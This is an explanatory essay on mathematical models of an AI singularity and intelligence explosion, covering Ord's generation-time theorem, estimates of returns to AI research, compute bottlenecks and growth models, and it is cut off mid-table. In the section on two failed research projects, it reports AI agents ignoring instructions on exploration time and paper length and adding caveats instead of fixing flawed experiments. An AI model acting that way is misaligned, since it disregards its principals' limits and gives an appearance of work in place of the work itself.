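If the total time for A to grow to infinity is finite, there is a singularity, provided that f(A) stays above zero at every level from the start upward. With a start at A = 1, the total time for f(A) = A² is 1. For f(A) = A, the time to reach level A is log A, which has no upper limit, so there is no singularity. Mathematicians call this test the Osgood condition, and *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) applies it to AI capability.

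For f(A) = A log A, the time to reach level A is log(log A) if A starts at about 2.7. This time also has no upper limit, so this double-exponential growth never becomes infinite. A still reaches 10^100 after only 5.4 units of time, compared with 229 for an exponential that starts at the same growth rate.

The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same borderline earlier, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). In his model, a logarithmic factor gave a double exponential with no singularity, but squaring the logarithm brought the singularity back. Successive doublings then take times that shrink roughly as 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16, and this infinite series adds up to only about 1.64.

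Real growth might follow A log A if two effects multiply. In Ord's example, A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because researchers learn a little from each other. Sandberg (2009) reports in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that Ray Kurzweil argued similarly that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users. But growth has to stay close to A log A, and Ord accepts that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push it out of this narrow range.

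Data can't settle which side of the borderline a process is on. Any feedback exponent p above 1 gives a singularity, but the closer p is to 1, the later it comes. If growth starts at 1% a year, the singularity comes in year 100 for p = 2, year 1,000 for p = 1.1 and year 10,000 for p = 1.01. Starting from A = 1 with p = 1.01, A reaches 2.73 in year 100, while an exponential reaches 2.72. More generally, Ord notes that the test depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity. A measured p above 1 is therefore some evidence of a coming singularity, but measurements over a limited range can't prove or exclude one.

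### Rounds that get shorter

A fixed step is too restrictive for AI research, since better systems might also complete each round faster. Ord therefore lets the generation time vary. Round n takes a time T_n and improves A by ΔA_n. The "Singularity Theorem" in his paper says that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if both of these hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
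- The improvements ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up without limit.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and they can add only a finite amount to A. If the improvements have a finite total, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times have a finite total and the improvements do not, infinitely many rounds take place before a fixed date, and together they carry A past every finite level.

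Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord compares two loops. In the first, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, round n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds just 1/n to A. Only the second loop has a singularity, because its additions to A sum to infinity within about 100.6 units of time, while the first loop's rounds take infinitely long in total.

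This example also shows that the theorem is a poor guide to speed. Suppose A starts at 1 in both loops. After four rounds, at about time 2.1, the loop without a singularity has reached roughly 10^620, while the loop with one has reached about 3. Even at time 100, just before its singularity, the loop with one has gained only about 500.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose every round takes exactly a year, and successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5. If this pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but there can be no singularity with only one round a year. Ord suggests that AI companies should have to report their generation times, particularly for training new models.

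### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Ord illustrates a singularity with a simplified version of a model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years when researchers work at human speed. AI systems then take over the work, running on the computers they improve. After each doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long:

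2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4. Now suppose that a round can never take less than some minimum time. The doublings speed up until they reach that minimum and then continue at a constant pace:

| Minimum generation time | Speed at year 4 | Speed at year 5 | Later growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
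| 1 year | 8 times | 16 times | 2-fold |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 64 times | 260,000 times | 4,096-fold |
| None | Infinite | – | – |

Any minimum step duration removes the singularity, but a shorter minimum allows much faster growth. Cutting it from three months to one month makes speed at year 5 about 500 times as high.

A delay has a similar effect in continuous models. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, found that any fixed delay removes the singularity from their model, though growth is still double-exponential if returns to research, r, are above 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, found that if a small extra gain in capability leads to R times as much after one development cycle, its growth rate can't exceed ln R divided by the length of the cycle. With R = 2 and a six-month cycle,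 the extra gain at most doubles every six months, however much research is under way.

The original model is somewhat different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that this would speed up in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. In his equations,

dc/dt = R x and d(ln x)/dt = a c

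c is the size of the computer science community, which starts at 1, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and a is (ln 2)/4. R here is yearly spending on AI. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much capacity as the whole human community. The community becomes infinite after about 4½ years if R is 1, 11 years if it is 0.1, and 21½ years if it is 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore delays the singularity less than fivefold.

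Solomonoff wrote that "infinity is a bit high" but thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of the middle case. Even this estimate relies on the equations very close to the point where they fail. When the community is 100 times its original size, the cost of computing has to halve every two weeks, and the singularity is only about six weeks away. Solomonoff knew that past cost reductions had depended on radically new technologies such as transistors and integrated circuits. It's hard to see how anyone could develop and manufacture such a technology in two weeks.

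Less dramatic improvements in computers can also produce a mathematical singularity. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models knowledge as speeding up computers, which then produce more knowledge. Growth is exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge, but there is a singularity if it is proportional to the square of knowledge. Moravec was surprised that such a modest assumption was enough. Computing power could grow with the square of knowledge if knowledge made each computer more powerful and also increased the number of computers.

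Similar thresholds apply to generation times. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and designs its successor that much faster, infinitely many generations together take 1.64 times as long as the first. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time has no limit. In both cases, the time per generation must keep falling towards zero.

### From human speed to machine speed

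Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades, and improving how developers train a model can take months. Some loops, such as an AI system rewriting the software that manages its work, take only seconds. But those loops improve only a small part of the system, and Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. His judgement is plausible for current methods, but he doesn't estimate how short generation times could get.

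If there is a minimum, and each round multiplies capability by about the same factor, he expects growth to go through these phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially at roughly its present pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research. Generation time falls, the growth rate rises, and growth is super-exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
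4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows and levels off.

A hyperbola could fit part of the second phase well, but the growth rate would start rising more slowly before the third phase began. With a three-month minimum in the earlier example, growth would be exponential from about year 4. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, capability would get close to it around year 8 instead of year 40, ignoring any slowdown on the way.

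The third phase depends on each round giving the same percentage gain. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear once generation time stopped falling. If the percentage gain kept rising with capability, as in A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)², growth would remain super-exponential even with rounds of fixed length. A minimum generation time is therefore enough to prevent a singularity, but it doesn't determine how fast growth will be.

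The level at which AI capability would stop growing is also unknown. The limits of intelligence itself might be very distant, but silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data could impose lower limits. Ord criticises discussions that assume an intelligence explosion would continue until AI reasoned perfectly.

### Infinity on one scale, 100% on another

Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system completes 90% of its tasks correctly, and this rises by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per failure is then

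100/(10 − t)

where t is the number of years. It is 10 at the start, 20 in year 5 and 100 in year 9, and it becomes infinite in year 10. The same steady improvement is linear on one measure and exactly hyperbolic on the other. In year 10 the system simply gets everything right, on that kind of task.

Switching between measures can also hide a singularity. If capability went to infinity on an open-ended scale, a test score capped at 100% would level off. This happens only when one measure has an upper limit and the other doesn't, so taking logarithms doesn't cause it.

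Ord compares this to the infinity at a black hole's edge in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations. Physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates. He warns that AI time horizons could mislead in the same way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long people need for the tasks that a system can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean that a system could do the kinds of tasks tested at any length, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. A time horizon also measures the length of tasks rather than speed, so a longer one need not shorten the generation time.

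A singularity in computing efficiency would similarly not guarantee that AI surpassed people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable solutions, so even with unlimited computing power, an AI system might not master tasks where nobody can reliably score the answers.

### Fast growth without a singularity

Some economists have rejected any model that produces a singularity. Sandberg describes a 2007 paper that applied this rule to dX/dt = gX^φ, where X is knowledge. If φ is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, and if φ is below 1, it started from zero at a finite date in the past, so the paper concluded that only exponential growth, with φ = 1, was possible. Sandberg objects that a simple model doesn't need to hold for all time. The equations of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists treat them as signs of where the theory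 stops applying.

Sandberg's objection seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from Ord's theorem. For AI policy, the size and speed of the rise before growth slows matter more than whether a model contains a singularity. Growth needn't be super-exponential to be dangerous. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace, while safety researchers, companies and governments might have little more time to respond than they do now.

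## When automated AI research would accelerate itself

If AI systems did all the work of AI research, progress would probably jump at first, because companies could run far more AI researchers than they employ human ones. Progress would keep speeding up only if each improvement added more research capacity than the next improvement required. Most published estimates put AI software slightly above that threshold, but their margins of error are wide, and the estimates can fall below it when they account for the computing power that experiments use.

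### Deriving the threshold

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. On a fixed stock of computers, the AI research workforce is proportional to efficiency, so L = CA, where C depends on how many computers there are. Putting this into the ideas production function gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The feedback exponent p is therefore 1 + λ − β, and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). When efficiency doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth is therefore hyperbolic if returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1, and exponential if r is 1. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero.

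The size of the workforce affects the pace of progress but not the threshold. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a human researcher's daily work corresponds to roughly 500,000 tokens. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, that output would match the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. Even with r below 1, such an increase could make progress much faster for a while before it slowed.

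The assumption that L is proportional to A holds exactly only if A measures how efficiently AI *runs*. Most data instead measure how efficiently developers can *train* a system to a given level, and better training produces more capable AI researchers rather than more of them. If doubling training efficiency has the same effect as multiplying the number of researchers by 2^c, the condition for acceleration becomes cλ > β, but nobody has measured c.

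### Estimates of r

When research input and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of input. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) divided the growth rate of efficiency by that of input for particular areas of AI and got values from 1 to 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated r at 1.2 for computer vision alone.

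In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill instead used a statistical model. They measured research input by the number of papers published in each field and combined it with existing estimates of how fast software had improved. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents their results alongside the others. The ranges are not all of the same kind, so they are only roughly comparable.

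| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Ho and Whitfill's widest range, from 0.38 to 2.71, is for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. Only their range for language models lies entirely above 1. The lowest central value is for chess, which also has the best data. Chess ratings show the strength of programs year by year, while the other areas have only an average rate of improvement.

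Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models took from computer vision. They therefore tried a second measure based on staff and computing power at OpenAI after 2022. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold (0.85 in logarithmic terms), computing power 3.7-fold (1.3) and software efficiency 3-fold (1.1). Giving computing power two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third yields an r of about 0.96. But this measure leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, and including it would raise r.

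A more serious problem is that all these estimates come from a period when computing power was growing very fast, so some gains that look like software progress may have depended on bigger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli summarises, retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. Of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, they attributed 2,700-fold to changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining gain was only 2.6-fold, or about 9% a year. That figure is probably too pessimistic for a company with a fixed stock of computers, since innovations that work only at large scale still help if the company already operates at that scale. The result still suggests that the estimates of r are too high, though most of them also leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would raise r.

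### Why λ can come out above 1

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central values across the three areas and get λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and r = 1.39. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as though researchers never duplicated each other's work. With a thousand times as many researchers, progress would be about 16,000 times as fast. Tadepalli and many economists cap λ at 1 for this reason, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic.

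The conflict is smaller than it looks, because data on steady growth determine the ratio λ/β much better than either exponent. An r of 1.39 fits λ = 1 and β = 0.72 equally well. The estimate of β also depends on how A is measured. If one researcher measures software by A and another by A², the second will find a β half as large and the same λ. The condition for acceleration doesn't change, because the workforce is then proportional to the square root of the new measure. The estimate of λ depends on how research input is measured. If the number of papers grew only half as fast as real research effort, using papers as the measure would double the estimates of both λ and r.

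The threshold depends only on the ratio, but the speed of acceleration depends on the difference λ − β. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that software improvements now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. With λ − β = 0.39, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. The table repeats the calculation for smaller values of λ with the same r.

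| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months until progress is ten times as fast | Gain in efficiency by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 | 370-fold |
| 1 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 | 3,900-fold |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 87% | 30 | 61,000-fold |

In each row the tenfold speed-up comes after 90% of the time to the model's singularity has passed, so r has to stay at 1.39 until close to the point where the model must fail. The 17-month figure also assumes that AI already does all the research, that training efficiency translates one for one into researchers, and that nothing else is scarce. The one-for-one assumption can be relaxed a little, but with these exponents, acceleration disappears if doubling training efficiency is equivalent to adding less than about 65% more researchers.

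The formula also sets no limit on how much work can happen at once. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. They mention a modified equation by the economist Philip Trammell that prevents such jumps but is harder to fit to data.

### Both range and efficiency have to improve

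These derivations begin when AI can do every research task. Tadepalli models what happens before then. In this model, AI's capability is the share α of research tasks it can do, and people do the rest. Its efficiency is how much it accomplishes per unit of computing power on those tasks. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one kind only partly makes up for doing less of another.

Suppose efficiency improves but the share of tasks doesn't. AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, and everyone waits for the people. With unlimited computing power, research output could reach at most

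L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the human workforce and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, an AI that could do half the tasks could raise research to no more than about 6 times what people would do alone. At 90% of tasks the limit is about 370 times.

Now suppose AI learns to do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient. The same computers have to cover more kinds of work, so the AI workforce is spread more thinly without getting any larger. A fixed workforce can't keep up with ideas that get harder to find, and progress slows. A software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating with no extra hardware or people, therefore requires two ratios to be above 1:

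- **Efficiency returns** are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.
- **Capability returns** are the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks, divided by (1 − σ) times the growth rate of research input.

In the long run, the smaller ratio determines whether progress accelerates. If AI took over every task, the human limit would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain, which is the earlier condition that r is above 1.

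For efficiency, Tadepalli pools four measures, focusing mainly on the fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The pooled estimate of efficiency growth is 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms. Research staff at leading companies has grown by about 0.86 a year, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

No public list shows which research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the share it can do from METR's time horizons. If longer tasks become rarer at a regular rate, as they do in METR's task set, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli counts only the 46% of growth in time horizons that another study attributes to software, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

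| | Baseline estimate | Middle value in simulations | 95% of simulations | Share above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The simulations vary all six inputs over the ranges in published work. Both conditions hold in 49% of the 200,000 runs. In another 37% only the capability condition holds, in 7% only the efficiency condition, and in 7% neither. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the width of each input's range, and those ranges reflect disagreement in the literature rather than measured frequencies.

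The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, because it depends only on which ratio is smaller. Efficiency returns are smaller in 80% of the runs. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth accelerate, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The four measures of efficiency growth range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, so better measurement could completely change the answer to whether research would accelerate.

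The model has gaps that could bias its results in either direction. It treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely more efficient, which may understate the value of that judgement. It also leaves out the computing power that experiments use.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computers as well as people. A fixed stock of hardware therefore limits the computing available for research, even if AI makes research labor abundant.

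In a moderate case, Ho and Whitfill assume that research output is K^(2/3) L^(1/3), where K is computing power for experiments and L is labour. They base the weights on spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, and adjustments for things like pay in shares raise the computing share from 59% to about 75%. With K fixed, doubling the workforce raises research output by only 26%. The effective value of r is then a third of the usual one, so the estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63. All the central estimates are below 1, and of the three ranges, only the one for language models still extends above 1, at its very top.

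The result is less favourable to acceleration if labour and experiments are stronger complements. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a common formula for combining two inputs, with a parameter ρ that is negative when they are complements. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. That is still an enormous increase, but progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find.

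One reply to this objection is that the ratio of researchers to computing power has changed by orders of magnitude, yet progress has continued. If the two were strong complements, whichever was scarcer should by now have stopped progress almost entirely. Davidson found this argument persuasive against the simple formula and concluded that ρ should be above −0.2. He thought it was weaker if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. This seems right, because the biggest runs have grown along with the supply of computers, so the number of such experiments a company can run has changed much less than its total computing power.

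Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested both possibilities in a 2025 paper. When they treated all computing power alike, labour and computing came out as substitutes, so AI researchers could make up for a lack of hardware. When they assumed that experiments have to grow with the largest models, the two appeared to be very strong complements. In that case, a fixed stock of computers would prevent an explosion even with r well above 1. More efficient software alone wouldn't help, because it improves experiments in the same proportion as the training runs they have to match.

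So the answer depends on whether small experiments can predict what works at large scale. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do it. But some important innovations, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more at large scale than at small. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving randomly chosen researchers different amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover. I think this is the most useful experiment proposed so far, because it would test the most important assumption. Its main drawback is that testing ideas at the largest scale costs as much as a leading company's own training run.

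### Training time, data and easy gains

Large training runs can take three months or more, which delays each round of feedback that depends on a new model. In the model by Li and colleagues with a fixed delay, the growth rate eventually rises by a factor of about r during each delay. With their illustrative r of 1.39 and a three-month delay, the growth rate would double roughly every six months. Training time therefore slows acceleration but does not prevent it. Developers can also improve a model repeatedly after its main training run, and more efficient training reaches a given level of performance sooner, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

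Data could be another constraint. Chan and colleagues expect internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. A data shortage may limit AI research less than most fields, because AI agents can try a change, measure the result and learn from it. This works less well in biology, where laboratory results come slowly. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that collecting examples of every job could take years with present methods, but that an explosion in software would produce methods that need fewer examples. That argument assumes the explosion can start before data runs short, which is plausible for AI research but doesn't follow for the rest of the economy.

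Another objection is that researchers have already made the easiest improvements. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicate text from training data and balancing model size against the amount of data. Such gains can happen only once. But β already allows for ideas getting steadily harder to find, so the objection holds only if the difficulty starts rising faster than it did in the past.

This will happen eventually, because efficiency has physical limits, but the estimates don't require the past pattern to last very long. The 370-fold gain in Chan and colleagues' calculation equals only about three years of progress at today's pace. Pretraining efficiency (for the main training run on large amounts of text) doubled about 15 times from 2012 to 2023, or once every eight or nine months. The calculation requires another eight or nine doublings. With λ at 0.75, it requires about 16, which is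 a much bolder extrapolation.

Feedback from outside AI software could also offset some of these limits. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes feedback from spillovers to other kinds of research and from the extra research that higher output can pay for.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, which is a judgement of how serious the risk is, not how probable. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in sixteen interviews. Eleven people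 named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data.

Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers can see unreleased systems, but they also have commercial reasons for optimism, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join such companies. The sample was also far from random, since many of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited had written about the subject or been recommended by other participants.

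Fifteen of the 25 distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and they often expected deciding to be harder to automate. Some described the missing ability as creativity or taste. Two thought telling good ideas from bad was more of a problem than producing them.

### Two failed research projects

A test published in August 2026 supports this distinction. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe what they call a "shadow evaluation". They gave AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. The human authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they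 would a conference submission.

Both agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human authors, but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, and ignored instructions on exploration time and maximum paper length.

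Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But bias is unlikely to explain such low scores, and a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in different software, had nearly all the same failings. Newer models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

AI does much better at research when a computer can check the answer. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, many with computer-checkable proofs. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no comparable way to check whether an experiment was worth running or a conclusion was justified.

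In Tadepalli's model, such judgement belongs to the human share of research, and the capability condition depends on how fast that share shrinks, not on its current size. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If the rest counts as human work, the human share fell from 99% to 74% in five months, or about 50% a year. The condition requires about 28% a year at Tadepalli's baseline values. But the 50% rate includes the effect of growing computing power. If software accounts for 46% of it, as in Tadepalli's treatment of time horizons, the rate falls to about 27%, almost exactly at the threshold. Two readings from one company are weak evidence, and the tasks that AI took over first were probably the easiest to automate.

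## From faster AI research to faster economic growth

Faster AI research speeds up the economy only if it leads to more goods and services, and producing those still takes a lot of human work. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas. The demographic transition broke that link, but AI could restore it. If machines can do what people do, extra output can buy more machines to do the work, including research. Most growth models imply that output would then grow far faster than it does now. Economists disagree mainly about how long the tasks that machines can't do would hold growth back.

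### Output that buys workers

Tom Davidson made the case for such a speed-up in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year the world economy doubles in about 2.6 years, compared with 23 years at 3%. Explosive growth needn't be super-exponential, since a steady 35% a year would qualify. Growth that rose gradually from 2% to 3% would be super-exponential but well below the 30% threshold.

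Davidson starts from the feedback loop in Kremer's model. That loop broke in the richest countries around 1880, when rising incomes stopped leading to larger families. AI that could substitute for people would restore the loop, because extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

Growth accelerates in this loop because the economy can turn output into more of every input. With a given technology, doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output. If technology also doubles, output quadruples. Today an economy can turn output into machines but not into workers, so adding machines brings diminishing returns. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that standard models of research-driven growth generally become explosive once an economy can turn output into labour too.

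Davidson's historical argument is that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Garfinkel's doubts about the ancient data weaken this argument, but they matter less for Davidson's other main argument, which uses models built to explain steady modern growth and changes only their assumption that machines can't replace people.

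Experts thought explosive growth was unlikely. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, every respondent thought it at least 90% likely that growth in output per head would average less than 5% a year until 2100. Davidson gave the survey limited weight because it didn't mention advanced AI or the longer historical record. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers.

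### Automating production, research or both

Davidson's loop requires AI to replace people both in making things and in research. These two changes have different effects, which Trammell and Korinek (2023) analyse separately in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.

Suppose first that machines can do all the work of production, including making more machines. Output is then roughly AK, where K is the number of machines and A is the number each machine can build in a year. If each machine can build half a machine a year and owners reinvest 40% of output, the stock of machines grows 20% a year, before wear and tear. If A improves by 2% a year, the growth rate rises to 20.4% the next year and keeps climbing, so growth is double-exponential. This requires robots that can do physical work, but it doesn't require research to speed up.

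Natural resources could slow this down. Less than 5% of income currently goes to them, and Trammell and Korinek consider a case where that share stays constant. If population is also fixed, the long-run growth rate is the growth rate of technology divided by (1 − the share of income that goes to machines). If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows 1.5% a year when a third of income goes to machines, and 20% a year when 95% does. Growth is no longer double-exponential, but it is more than ten times as fast as before. If the economy couldn't find substitutes for scarce resources, their share of income would rise and growth would eventually slow.

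Now suppose that machines do all the research, but production still needs people. Technological progress can keep accelerating on its own only if returns to research, r, are above 1, the same condition as for AI software. For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of only about a third, so automating research alone has a small long-run effect. If the population grows 1% a year, technology eventually improves by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

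The temporary effect could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the chip stock has been doubling about every ten months. A few years of rapid progress might also be enough to invent machines that could automate production.

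Returns to research might also be higher for machines than for people. As research has expanded, it may have drawn in less able people, whereas a company can run any number of copies of its best AI researcher. One study that adjusts for this estimates r at about 0.6. But some knowledge comes only from making and using things, and if AI research depends on that knowledge, it can't get far ahead of the rest of the economy.

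When machines do part of both jobs, the two effects reinforce each other. In the simplest version,

Y = A K^α and growth rate of A ∝ K^ξ / A^β

where α measures how strongly output responds to machines, and ξ measures how strongly research does. If machines do all the research, ξ equals λ. When owners reinvest a constant share of output, K grows in proportion to output, so K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the second equation shows that growth is hyperbolic if

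ξ/(1 − α) > β

With ξ = 1 and β = 3, the condition holds if α is above two-thirds, compared with about one-third today. So growth would be hyperbolic if machines did all the research and their share of production more than doubled, even if ideas kept getting harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimate.

| What machines can do | Long-run growth |
| --- | --- |
| All production, with fixed technology | Exponential, and much faster than now |
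| All production, with steadily improving technology | Double-exponential |
| The same, with natural resources receiving a fixed 5% of income | Exponential, and more than ten times as fast as before |
| All research, with r at one-third | A temporary boost, then slightly faster than before |
| All research, with r above 1 | Hyperbolic |
| All production and all research | Hyperbolic, however quickly ideas get harder to find |

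### When research fields speed each other up

These equations treat technology as a single quantity, but better chips help software researchers and better software helps chip designers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models these links between fields. In the paper, "explosive" growth means super-exponential growth, rather than growth above 30% a year.

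Their model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth is super-exponential if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

A simplified example with two fields shows how the technological loop works. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, spending is fixed, and the amount of research it can do depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. When research effort doubles, software can double r_software times and chips r_chips times before their growth rates fall back to where they started. These gains multiply research effort by 2^(r_software + r_chips). Growth therefore accelerates if

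r_software + r_chips > 1

If r is 0.6 in each field, progress in either field alone would slow down, but together they accelerate. Estimates of r for software are close to 1, and Bloom and colleagues' chip data imply an r of about 5, so combined acceleration looks easy to achieve, although the chip estimate assumes that chips gained nothing from research in other industries. New chip designs also can't speed up research until factories have made the chips, a delay this example ignores.

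Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and other sectors are 5% automated, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

The simulation takes full automation of software research as given and doesn't predict when it will happen, so it is not a forecast for 2032. It also assumes that past trends in AI progress are a good guide to the returns from automated research, although computing power grew very fast during that period. Since the model must fail before its singularity, the result is better evidence that growth could rise sharply within a few years than of how high it could go. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, but many economists doubt that it will.

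### Weak links

A weak link is a task that limits total output because no amount of other work can replace it. Suppose 100 people make furniture, and each piece takes one person-day of design and one of building. With 50 designers and 50 builders, they finish 50 pieces a day. The table shows what happens if AI takes over some of the work and does it instantly.

| What AI does | Pieces a day if nobody changes jobs | Pieces a day if designers can also build |
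| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50 | 50 |
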